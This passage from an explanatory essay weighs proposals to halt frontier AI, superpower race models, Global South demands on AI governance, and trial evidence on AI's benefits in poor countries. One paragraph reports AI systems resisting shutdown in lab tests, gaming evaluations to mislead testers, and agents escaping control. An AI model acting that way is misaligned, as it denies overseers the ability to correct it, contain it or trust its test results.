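Barnett and Scher (2025), who also co-wrote the treaty, had set out a broader plan a few months earlier in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They list about 400 research questions and ask governments to prepare an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work if governments decide to. They favour using it for a long halt, and they list "Slow AI benefits" as one of the drawbacks. They also concede that history offers no close parallel, because earlier bans on dangerous technologies often gave up only modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to become extremely useful before the point where they think progress must stop.

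Barnett and Scher would allow narrow AI for problems in biology and medicine during a halt, and more activities as scientists came to understand AI better. They expect AI to produce benefits worth sharing even if its capabilities stop advancing, and they ask how countries could share them. They also list benefit-sharing and access to models among the possible incentives for bringing more compute under joint control, and sanctions among the possible penalties.

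That makes benefit-sharing mainly a way to get countries to join. The draft treaty takes a similar approach. Its preamble refers to preserving access to AI's benefits, and countries that join could buy chips normally denied to outsiders. But none of its fifteen articles requires the leading countries to give anyone models, compute or money. Such inducements will go mostly to countries whose cooperation is valuable, such as those with many chips or the factories to make them. Malawi might not be offered much, because it has little leverage.

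### The interest of developing countries

AI may endanger poor countries more than rich ones. The United Nations panel found that the global South is disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because it relies on foreign software, is less able to limit and recover from attacks, and lacks the data that AI systems need to work well there.

Software flaws show how this could happen. The panel described a frontier model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The makers of the Firefox browser used advanced models to help fix 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. A large bank may install such fixes within days, while a ministry with two technicians and old computers may take months. An attacker with a similar model could use that time to break in.

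The example also shows a drawback of restriction. Developers gave the most capable of these models only to chosen organisations. This protected countries that are slow to fix their software, but it prevented everyone outside the group from using the models to check their own systems.

The panel also found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems trying to avoid being shut down have violated safety instructions. Leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results, so a good test score is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests that failures of control can affect other people's computers.

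Together, these findings give developing countries a strong reason to want catastrophe prevented, but they don't show that a halt is the best way to prevent it. The panel based its finding about vulnerability on structural weaknesses rather than a count of attacks, and the finding concerns misuse, most of which falls far short of catastrophe. The panel did not endorse a halt, and its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

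Some governments in the global South already treat safety as their own concern. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security critical priorities, linked them closely to inclusion for India and the global South, and asked for fair access to compute and data.

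### When a superpower would choose to pause

A treaty also needs the United States and China, and critics say that each gains by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to show when this is false. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

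In the model, two superpowers each choose to race or pause. A country that pauses and still wins builds superintelligence safely. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of it, a figure based on surveys of experts. A safe win has a value of 1. The loser of a safe contest gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so if W is 1, the winner takes everything.

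The key variable is C, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the value of a safe win. Both countries suffer this harm, no matter who caused it. C can be greater than 1, because extinction may be a much greater loss than supremacy is a gain.

Suppose the two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and they are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, but a win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15C on average. Racing is better if 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) is more than 0.5, which is true when C is below about 1.6. Above that, each country prefers to pause if it trusts the other to pause. If the other country races, a country that pauses has only about an 18% chance of winning, and pausing is better only when C is above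 about 8.9.

The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these thresholds for evenly matched countries:

| Situation | Both race if C is below | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little technical uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the gains, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

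Between the two thresholds, the result depends on trust. Each country would stop if it knew the other had, so verification could make a pause possible. When the countries are unevenly matched, the leader may pause while the other races to overtake it.

A government that believed the 15% figure and cared about extinction would presumably put C well above 8.9. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates, but argue that governments act on the cost they perceive, and that this perceived cost is rising. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and President Biden's executive order of the same year. This supports their conclusion only weakly, because a government can set up a safety institute without intending to pause, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

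The model also leaves out the loss from benefits arriving later under a joint pause. If that loss were a tenth of the value of a safe win for each country, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to about 2.4. The omission matters even more for countries that are not in the race. Under the model's assumptions, a country with no chance of winning should always want both superpowers to pause, because their race exposes it to disaster without any added benefit. If the delay counts as a loss, such a country might reasonably prefer some risk to a long wait.

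### Who would control a halt

A temporary halt could become permanent. The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They add that leaders may want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first, and governments could argue about those for decades. Researchers would also have to build their record mostly on models weaker than the ones they need to make safe.

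The treaty's voting rules make a long halt more likely. Its Executive Council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, and either could block a proposal to loosen the restrictions. Barnett and Scher say a halt should last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". Defenders can reply that governments can end a halt that has gone on too long but can't reverse extinction. They can also point to the draft's review conferences of all members every three years, though these can't overrule the Council. A treaty that lapsed unless its members renewed it would guard better against an overlong halt, but it would also give a country planning to cheat a date to prepare for.

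Developing countries can also object that the two powers in charge already hold most of the world's compute and make most of its notable models. The treaty would at least bind those powers too, but they would keep their finished models, and other countries would get access only if the owners agreed. No country could import chip-making equipment without both powers' consent. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed, even if other members objected.

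Leaving would be hard as well. A departing country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. It could still face sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes if others had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues argue that the two-member Council reflects where power lies and can make decisions quickly, and they would allow it to grow. This design may be necessary to get the superpowers to sign, but to other governments it looks much like the arrangement Dar warned about. This is a strong objection to the draft, but not to putting catastrophe first, since a treaty could have the same training limits and a more representative council.

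### Absolute priority or great weight

Putting the prevention of catastrophe first can mean giving it *absolute priority* or giving it *great weight*. A person who gives it absolute priority would refuse any increase in the probability of catastrophe, however large the benefit, and would consider missed uses of AI only when choosing between equally safe policies. A person who gives it great weight would accept a small enough increase in risk for a large enough benefit.

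Giving the prevention of catastrophe absolute priority is hard to defend. Much useful research in biology and computing might slightly raise the chance of catastrophe, so the rule could forbid work that would save millions of lives. The rule also doesn't clearly favour a halt, because if McAleese is right that superintelligence could reduce other threats to survival, someone who cared only about minimising total risk might sometimes want it sooner.

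Scher and colleagues do not clearly hold this view, though they call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and a halt "the only acceptable solution". Someone can refuse a 10% risk without refusing every risk. Scher and colleagues also advise world leaders to weigh risks and benefits for pauses of different lengths. They would let chip production continue because chips are so useful, even though destroying existing chips would slow down a country that tried to cheat. Barnett and Scher leave open whether cost-benefit analysis should be the main way to decide which AI activities to allow.

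The 2025 statement comes closer to giving the prevention of catastrophe absolute priority, since it requires safety and public support and lists no benefit that could override them. But it requires broad scientific consensus rather than certainty. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from catastrophe as finite, so in their model a large enough advantage can still justify a race.

Bengio and colleagues don't recommend a particular policy, but they say that understanding AI's risks will let institutions act in proportion to their severity and likelihood. They warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. A government that follows this advice has to weigh what its people would lose under a restriction against how much danger it would remove.

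## The case against treating access and safety as a trade

Many civil society groups in the global South think poor countries get a bad deal from AI on present terms, and that different rules could make it both more useful to them and less dangerous. These groups reject the assumption, usually made by governments that weigh AI's benefits against its dangers, that getting more of the benefits means accepting more of the dangers.

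The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of 45 organisations, and the Global South Alliance, a network of 26 (CADE, 2026), made this case in a joint statement before the Geneva dialogue of July 2026. CIPESA (2026), a digital-policy organisation for eastern and southern Africa that belongs to the Alliance, published the full text.

### AI extractivism

"Extractivism" usually describes economies that export minerals or crops and keep little of the value. The coalitions see the same pattern in AI. Poorer countries supply minerals, land, energy, water, data and much of the undervalued labour behind AI models, while a few American and Chinese companies keep most of the profit and control.

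The coalitions say those companies account for over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. That is close to the UN panel's figures, although the panel counted the largest clusters by location, not ownership. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites an analysis of web traffic by the think tank RAND, in which American language models received about 93% of visits in August 2025 and Chinese ones about 6%.

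In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a written submission from May 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum warned that efforts to close the AI divide could lead to "adverse incorporation", in which a country joins the AI economy on terms that keep it weak. Suppose a health ministry gives a foreign company its patient records in return for a cheap diagnostic tool. The country's clinics use more AI as a result, but the company uses the records to improve the tool, then raises the price once the clinics depend on it.

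The coalitions have good evidence that power over AI is concentrated, but they don't estimate what poorer countries lose and gain overall. A nurse may get far more from a free chatbot than her data is worth to its developer. If so, her country gains from AI but still gets an unfairly small share, which is a reason to bargain harder rather than refuse the technology.

### The demands and the reasons for them

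The coalitions want AI developers to follow the *precautionary principle*, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. The Forum argues that voluntary safety commitments have failed. It wants mandatory risk assessments before anyone deploys a high-risk system, and audits afterwards.

They also want a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI that seriously endangers human rights. Their examples are remote biometric recognition (such as picking out faces in a crowd), social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. The Forum would lift such moratoria once adequate safeguards and oversight exist. The coalitions also support a proposed UN treaty that would make multinational companies answerable for abuses in cross-border supply chains.

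The coalitions base their case for funding on a principle from climate agreements, "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every country shares the problem, but those that did more to cause it and can afford more should do more. The coalitions argue that trade, tax and intellectual property rules already move wealth from South to North, so richer countries should help pay for AI that poorer countries run themselves.

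They would spend some of that money on a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that governments fund jointly. It would link research centres through a central hub and give researchers in developing countries public compute. The Forum favours this because private investors avoid projects with high risks and low returns, and AI infrastructure in poor countries often has both. The coalitions add that even open-source models often depend on private companies' servers.

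Last, they demand control over data. They think a single worldwide rule on data flows would suit the companies best placed to exploit the data, so they want each country to set its own terms. They also want communities to have a say over data that doesn't identify anyone. For example, a farming district could decide who uses its soil records to build a product.

### Who benefits from the claim that poor countries need AI

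The Forum complained that a "pro-industry approach" tends to dominate debates about AI safety, and that powerful countries use the pressure to catch up to push developing ones into bad trade deals. Its submission doesn't name any deals or companies, so readers can't use it to check the charge. They can still compare what the two sides asked for in Geneva. ICC's *Joint business statement calls for enabling policy frameworks* (2026) sets out the position of business groups convened by the International Chamber of Commerce.

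| Matter | Business groups | Civil society coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle | Gaps in infrastructure, skills, data and policy | Control of AI by a few companies and countries |
| Funding | Public investment and public-private partnerships | International public finance |
| Compute | Wider access, with business expanding cloud services | A global public facility |
| Data | Flows across borders, with protection for privacy, security and intellectual property | National control and community stewardship |
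| Safety | Proportionate rules and shared testing methods | Precaution, mandatory assessments and a moratorium on some systems |
| Standards | Market-driven | Binding, with a basis in human rights law |
| Liability | Spread along the supply chain according to who can manage each risk | A binding treaty on multinational companies |
| Workers | Training in AI and technical skills | A global minimum standard for decent work |

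Several of the business requests would help companies sell AI. Public money for power lines and broadband creates customers, and free movement of data lets a company serve many countries from one place. The liability request could be fair or unfair, depending on how governments apply it. A hospital in Lusaka can train its staff to use a foreign model properly, but it can't inspect the model for hidden faults, so making the hospital pay for them would be a poor choice.

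The business groups also declared that whether AI can contribute to development is "no longer" the question. That leaves out much of what the coalitions dispute, which is how large the contribution is and who benefits from it. But a claim can be true even when sellers profit from it. Vaccine makers, for example, gain when governments correctly believe that vaccines save lives. The claim that poor countries need AI has to be judged on evidence of what AI does there.

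The two sides agree on more than the charge suggests. Both say that access to the technology isn't enough, and both want more compute and skills in developing countries. The South Centre also said that access without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion". UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a summary from the UN's office for digital technologies, lists four areas of emerging agreement that the dialogue's co-chairs observed. The first includes building capacity, "not access alone", and none of the four includes a moratorium.

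African businesses seem to share some of the coalitions' worries. AfICTA, an African alliance of technology businesses, leaves the request for data to flow across borders out of its version of the *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). It asks instead for policies on which data other countries may see, to protect "privacy and sovereignty".

The business groups' best reply is that private investment brings access. Companies build the data centres, networks and applications, and according to the business statement, they also train workers and help small firms adopt AI. The spread of ChatGPT supports this. A private company built it, and middle-income countries became a large part of its market without a treaty or a public fund.

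The reply is much weaker for the poorest countries, which have few ChatGPT users and almost no data centres. That fits the Forum's claim that investors avoid high risks and low returns. The business groups partly concede the point by asking for public investment in the least developed countries. But the Forum admits that a crisis in public finance for development makes this money hard to raise, so a country that turned down private investment today might wait a long time for the public alternative.

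### Whom a government speaks for

A delegate can truthfully say that AI will benefit a country even if it ruins some of its people. Suppose AI saves the country's firms $300 million a year, while 20,000 call-centre workers lose $5,000 each. The workers lose $100 million in total, so the country is $200 million better off. Many economists would call this a potential improvement, because the firms could compensate the workers and still gain, but nothing obliges them to. When the work is outsourced, the firm that saves the money may be a bank in London, which the government in Manila can't easily tax.

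An AI system that a government wants can harm minorities in its country. A police ministry may see face recognition as a benefit of AI, but the ethnic group that the police watch would be safer without it. The coalitions' moratorium would therefore restrict governments in the South as well as companies in the North.

Official statements give less space to the people who lose out within developing countries. None of the South Centre's seven requests in Geneva was about workers. The organisation did separately note that AI affects workers unequally, and it called for a "just transition", meaning help for people whose jobs change or disappear.

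Fear of losing jobs to AI is strongest in some of the countries that sell office work abroad. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports a survey of 60,458 adults in 61 countries, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026 by Gallup International (separate from the American polling company Gallup). Net worry, the share of people worried that AI could take their job minus the share who weren't, was +61 points in the Philippines, +40 in India and +36 in Indonesia. Malaysia scored +9, according to The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (2026). The averages were +7 in low-income countries, 0 in middle-income ones and −20 in high-income ones.

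Yet people in developing countries also tend to expect more good from AI than people in rich ones do. In a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) survey, about 70% of people in countries with low or medium human development expected AI to raise productivity, according to The Star's *Developing nations expect AI productivity boost soon, UN finds* (2025). The survey covered 21 countries and 36 languages, according to UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025). GZERO Media (June 2026) described a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Nigeria had the largest net share of people who thought AI would be good for society, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies trust AI more, even after researchers adjust for age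 and education.

Some of this optimism probably reflects who answers the questions. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* reports a survey of 61,316 people in 32 countries in August and September 2025, in which 92% of Nigerians called AI tools important in their daily lives. But when Pew, an American research centre, interviewed people in Nigeria face to face a few months earlier, 32% had heard nothing about AI, so the 92% figure can hardly describe the whole country. The same caution applies to the 32-country survey's finding that 58% of people in the South, against 35% in the North, expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys.

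The Pew survey reported in *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) is better evidence on people with little exposure to AI. Pew surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States, and asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited.

| Country | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | Had heard nothing about AI |
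|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 35% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 32% |
| South Africa | 30% | 42% | 18% | 34% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 49% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 43% |
| Mexico | 35% | 47% | 13% | 27% |
| Argentina | 39% | 41% | 13% | 28% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 30% |

In all eight countries, more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited, though only slightly more in India and Nigeria. About a quarter of Indians gave no answer. Brazil was among the most worried countries in this poll but among the most hopeful in the Public First poll, so the results depend a lot on the question asked.

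Gallup and Pew surveys from September 2026 differ in a similar way. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across the 37 countries Gallup polled. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) counts 34 countries where feelings were more positive than negative. *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US* (GZERO Media, 2026) calls it a Gallup-Microsoft survey, and Microsoft sells AI. Pew also surveyed 37 countries and found pessimism about jobs and inequality, according to *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026).

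Both results can be right, since someone can feel hopeful about AI and also expect it to destroy jobs. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Many refused to choose between hope and worry. One South African called ChatGPT his company's 15th employee, then worried about lost jobs and said "This thing is gonna kill us". Gallup switched to a separate yes-or-no question for each feeling.

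Governments that ask for access therefore agree with much of their public, and those that want to regulate AI for themselves may too. Pew found that 89% of Indians and 74% of Indonesians trusted their own country to regulate it. But people are more worried about jobs than most official speeches suggest. Shettima's refusal to surrender to "paranoia" is also a poor match for public opinion, because Nigerians were about as likely to be mainly concerned about AI as mainly excited.

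National surveys can't establish what minorities want. Gallup International interviewed about 1,000 people per country, so a group that makes up 5% of the population would account for about 50 of them. The margin of error for 50 people is roughly 14 percentage points, even with a perfectly random sample.

### Whether the trade disappears

For some dangers, the coalitions are right that a country needn't choose between access and safety. It could forbid the police to scan faces in a crowd and still let nurses use the best available model to read X-rays. It could also ban spyware and social scoring with almost no loss to clinics or farms.

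Other demands conflict with each other. The Forum wants choices about innovation to respect the "full sovereignty" of every nation, but it also wants international bans on some systems. A government that likes face recognition will cite its sovereignty to oppose the ban.

Stricter testing can also delay useful tools. After the dialogue, five coalitions, including the Forum and the Alliance, also asked in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) for mandatory thresholds for how well AI performs for different groups of people in high-stakes settings such as clinics. If a tool catches about 90% of cases, researchers need about 138 confirmed patients from each group to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points. If the disease affects one person in 100, they must examine about 14,000 people per group. The rule could have caught the tool that ordered too many laboratory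 tests in Nigeria, but it would delay good tools longest for groups with the least data available about them.

The joint statement leaves out loss of control over AI, so it doesn't directly answer people who want to halt frontier training. Nobody can show that the next frontier model is safe, which might seem to justify a halt as a precaution. But the draft treaty's cap on training would also prevent the coalitions' proposed public network from using as much computation on a model as DeepSeek used for V3. The coalitions' climate principle could also cause trouble, because the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied it by capping emissions only in richer countries. Supporters of a halt most fear a similar exemption from training limits. The coalitions mainly want richer countries to pay more, which a treaty could require without exempting anyone.

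The clearest conflict is over open models. The five coalitions asked governments to promote them, but also to ban or suspend AI systems that "meaningfully enhance" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A laboratory in Kampala might adapt an open-weight model to design a test for a local virus, while someone else might use the same model to make the virus deadlier. Once the developer publishes such a model, nobody can recall it, but if a government forbids publication, the laboratory can't keep its own copy or adapt it freely.

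The developer could keep the model on its own servers and screen each request, but the laboratory would then depend on a foreign company, as the coalitions fear. A public network could run the servers instead. Its staff would still have to turn away some honest researchers, because a request to study how a virus spreads can look much like one to make it spread faster.

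## How much would developing countries gain from AI?

AI tools have helped pupils in Ghana learn mathematics and clinics in Bangladesh examine more patients, sometimes at very low cost. Trials of other tools found no average benefit, and in one, weaker businesses ended up worse off. Forecasts for whole economies are positive but fairly modest. The World Bank's most optimistic scenario adds 0.8 percentage points a year to growth in developing countries.

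The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign a tool by lottery so that the groups they compare otherwise differ only by chance. Even a good trial can leave the main question open if it ends before researchers measure the outcome that matters. For example, they may find that a tool lets a clinic examine more eyes without checking whether it saves patients' sight.

### Tutoring

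Rori is a mathematics tutor that pupils text on WhatsApp. Rising Academies, a school network based in Ghana, built it around more than 500 short lessons. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024), Owen Henkel and colleagues studied about 1,000 pupils in grades 3 to 9 at 11 of the network's schools. All the pupils had their normal mathematics lessons, and one group also used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall. Both groups took a mathematics test twice over eight months, and the researchers compared their improvement.

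By the World Bank's figures, the Rori group improved by 0.36 standard deviations more. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of this size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to above about 64% of it. The World Bank describes the result as nearly a full year of mathematics for as little as $5 a student.

The size of "a year of learning" depends on the conversion used. Elsewhere in the same report, the World Bank equates one standard deviation with at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in low- and middle-income countries, because pupils there learn so little in a typical year. By that conversion, Rori would be worth about 1.7 years. The change in class rank is a safer guide because it doesn't depend on this conversion.

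The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of Rori from the effect of more time on mathematics. Pupils with Rori got an extra hour of mathematics a week, and some of them might have improved with an hour of worksheets. The $5 is the running cost, so a school that has to buy phones or pay a supervisor would spend more. Rising Academies both built the tutor and ran the schools. Although the World Bank calls the study a randomised trial, Henkel and colleagues describe a comparison of similar schools. With only 11 schools, one unusually good head teacher could shift the result.

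A 2025 trial in Nigeria by De Simone and colleagues has a stronger design, because they used a lottery to choose which secondary pupils could join. Pupils in the six-week after-school programme studied English using a chatbot based on GPT-4, with guidance from teachers. Those who took part scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test, but that test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which ordinary lessons did not teach. The gain in English alone was 0.23. They also scored 0.21 higher on their ordinary end-of-year school exam, which is the most convincing result because the programme's designers did not help set that exam. Here too, though, the pupils had extra lessons as well as AI, so the gains may not be due to AI alone.

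The gains in Ghana and Nigeria are near the top of the range. The World Bank combined 17 estimates from six studies in five countries and found an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations from about 30 sessions, enough to lift an average pupil above about 55% of the class. It warned that even this average may be too high, because small pilots with good results are more likely to be published.

Some AI tutoring did harm. In Türkiye, researchers gave one group of pupils a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. These pupils did better while they had it, but after losing it they scored about 0.09 standard deviations below pupils who had never used it, apparently because they had let the chatbot do the practice problems for them. A version with safeguards for learning reduced the harm.

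### Clinics

AI is well suited to screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and has helped do this in India. A camera photographs the retina, software grades the image, and patients with healthy eyes don't need to see a specialist. Researchers in Bangladesh randomly assigned 105 clinic days to run with or without such software. According to the World Bank, the clinic could screen 39.5% more patients a day with the software.

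Faster results also help patients follow through on referrals. In a randomised trial in Rwanda, patients who received immediate AI grading were 30.1% more likely to go to the specialist they were referred to than those who waited for human grading. The Indian state of Tamil Nadu has since introduced AI screening on a large scale.

None of these figures measures how many people kept their sight. Screening prevents blindness only if the patient reaches a specialist who can treat the disease, and India's good results depended partly on an existing network that followed up with patients. The software can also fail in an ordinary clinic. One eye-screening tool rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because the lighting differed from that in its training images.

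The value of AI for tuberculosis depends heavily on what a clinic already has. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended software that reads chest X-rays. Low-income countries have fewer than 1,000 radiologists between them, so in many places nobody would otherwise read the X-rays. The Indian government assessed one product in Maharashtra and found it more accurate and cheaper than radiologists. But when health workers at mobile lung clinics in Nigeria added AI-read X-rays to questions about symptoms, they found only eight more cases, at a much higher cost. The software licences and portable X-ray machines were both expensive, so AI saves money most easily where clinics already take X-rays.

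The evidence is weaker for general chatbots that advise health workers, although these come closest to an AI that could stand in for a missing doctor. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by staff of Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with and without the tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment when clinicians had AI Consult. The study didn't find a significant difference in how patients fared.

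Penda was also unusually well prepared. It already had electronic records with automatic reminders, and its staff had learned from an earlier chatbot that people ignore a tool with too many alerts. A clinic that keeps its notes on paper couldn't simply switch on AI Consult.

Other studies of this kind have had mixed results. The World Bank describes a clinical trial in Kenya in which a chatbot's feedback improved record-keeping and made clinicians follow guidelines on drugs and doses more closely, but did not significantly improve patients' health. In a Nigerian study, the model did not reliably catch missed diagnoses. The health workers liked its advice but were poor at telling good advice from bad, which is worrying because workers who could reliably tell the difference would need the advice less. In Rwanda, researchers tested whether a model could decide on referrals by listening to consultations,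 but nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

Advice to patients may be easier to get right. PROMPTS is a text-message service that answers new and expectant mothers' questions in Swahili. In a randomised trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, women who used it knew more and sought care more often. The trial is encouraging because more than 3 million people have now enrolled in the service, although seeking care helps only if the care is good.

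### Farms, firms and public offices

Farmers in Telangana, in southern India, have to decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. Burlig and colleagues gave farmers in a randomly chosen subset of 250 villages a forecast of its arrival weeks ahead. Those who learned that the season would be better than they expected spent up to a third more on their farms. Those who learned it would be worse cut back, and ended up with net savings as much as $560 higher.

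The foreword to the World Bank's report shortens this to "savings of as much as $560 per small farmer". That is the largest figure for one group, not a typical profit, and farmers who plant less have more money in hand partly because they spent less on seed and fertiliser. The World Bank also reports that access to monsoon forecasts brought benefits more than half as large as those of large irrigation schemes.

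The trial measured the value of a good forecast, regardless of how it is made. AI makes such forecasts cheap to produce. Conventional forecasting needs a lot of measurements and computing power, whereas a trained AI model may run on a laptop. Google's flood-forecasting system now offers 80 countries free warnings about as good as those available in Europe, and it doesn't need long records from river gauges.

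Otis and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya and gave a random half of them a business adviser based on GPT-4, which they could consult on WhatsApp. The rest got an ordinary business guide. On average the AI adviser made no difference to revenue or profit, but businesses that had been doing well before the trial gained about 15 to 20%, depending on the version of the study, and those that had been doing badly lost about 8 to 10%.

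Both groups asked for advice. According to the World Bank, the weaker owners were more likely to act on generic suggestions that didn't suit their business, while the stronger ones pressed for advice that did. A shopkeeper with thin margins can lose money by following standard advice to offer discounts. So the owners who most needed a good adviser were the least able to use this one. Training may help. In a study of more than 500 start-ups in middle- and high-income countries, those that learned how other firms had used AI adopted it 44% more and almost doubled their revenue. But these start-ups were in an accelerator programme, so the result may not apply to struggling market traders.

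Governments have had both successes and failures with predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies instead of writing text. In Sierra Leone, a tool for managing medical supplies increased access to essential medicines by 19%. In Bangladesh, researchers trained a model to identify the poorest 21% of households from mobile-phone records, so that the government could send them cash. The model identified only 32% of these households, while a conventional survey of what people own identified 52% and random selection would have identified 21%. Some of the poorest households had no phone, or changed numbers too often to trace.

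The table ranks these uses by how well the evidence supports a real benefit.

| Use | Best evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Randomised trials in Bangladesh and Rwanda, large programmes in India | 39.5% more patients a day; 30.1% more likely to follow a referral | No count of people who kept their sight |
| Tutoring | Six studies in five countries | 0.12 standard deviations on average, 0.36 in Ghana | Small pilots, often with extra lesson time |
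| Monsoon forecasts | One randomised trial in 250 villages | Up to a third more spending, or up to $560 in net savings | One Indian state |
| Advice to clinicians | Studies in Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda | Fewer errors at Penda | No significant gain in patients' health |
| Business advice | One randomised trial of 640 entrepreneurs | No average gain | Weaker businesses lost money |

The Nigerian pupils and Kenyan entrepreneurs in these trials used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. A newer model might detect that a shopkeeper has left out something important and prompt for it, but it still couldn't treat the patients it diagnoses. The trials probably understate what AI can do where poor advice was the problem, and they provide little evidence about places where something else was missing.

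### Jobs

Economists usually estimate how AI will affect jobs by splitting each occupation into tasks, having experts or an AI model score how much of each task AI could do, and counting the people in each occupation. They class an occupation as open to automation if AI could do nearly all of its tasks, and as open to a productivity gain if AI could do only some of them, because the worker would stay and get more done.

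Using this method, the World Bank (2026) estimates that AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income countries. It could make workers more productive in another 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries. Poorer countries face less disruption mainly because a smaller share of their people work at desks.

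In the foreword to the report, Gill writes that "less than a tenth" of jobs in developing economies are susceptible to automation, against "more than a third" in high-income ones. The first figure is compatible with the main text's 4.5%, but the second is more than twice its 14.2%. The report doesn't explain the mismatch, though a footnote suggests one possible reason. The main text counts roughly the top quarter of occupations as exposed to AI, while some other studies count the top half and so get much larger shares. Another possibility is that the foreword's figure for high-income countries includes all exposed jobs, not just those at risk, since 14.2% and 18.7% add up to about a third. The main text's figures are the better ones to use because the World Bank explains how it got them.

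Neither set of scores is a forecast. A clerk's job can be open to automation for decades without being automated if the office has no reliable internet connection, and the scores leave out new work that AI creates. They also cover only generative AI. If robots became able to do manual work, the share of jobs in developing countries that AI could affect might pass 50% by 2035.

So far, developing countries have lost little work to AI overall, but the losses are concentrated in important jobs. A study of online job advertisements in 84 economies found a clear fall in listings in high-income countries after ChatGPT appeared, and no significant fall elsewhere. But in South Asia, monthly listings for the white-collar jobs that AI can most easily replace fell by about 20%. On one large freelance platform, work outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, although other studies found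 that AI increased outsourcing or had no effect on it.

A small number of such jobs can account for a large share of a country's growth. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. The 4.5% figure therefore understates what a country could lose if it is counting on office work for foreign clients for its growth. About 1.3 million people work in that industry in the Philippines.

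### Growth

Growth projections start from the same task scores, and most of the projections that the World Bank uses rely on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, if AI makes an activity cheaper, the whole economy's productivity rises by roughly the saving multiplied by that activity's share of the economy.

Suppose AI can help with tasks that make up 20% of a rich country's economy, and firms use it for a quarter of those tasks and cut the cost of that quarter by 30%. Productivity rises by 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30, or 1.5%. In a poorer country, AI might help with tasks that make up 10% of the economy, and firms might use it for a tenth of them. With the same 30% saving, productivity rises by 0.3%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the World Bank's estimates, in which advanced economies gain more than twice as much as developing ones. About two-thirds of that difference comes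 from slower adoption, and the rest from having fewer tasks that AI can help with.

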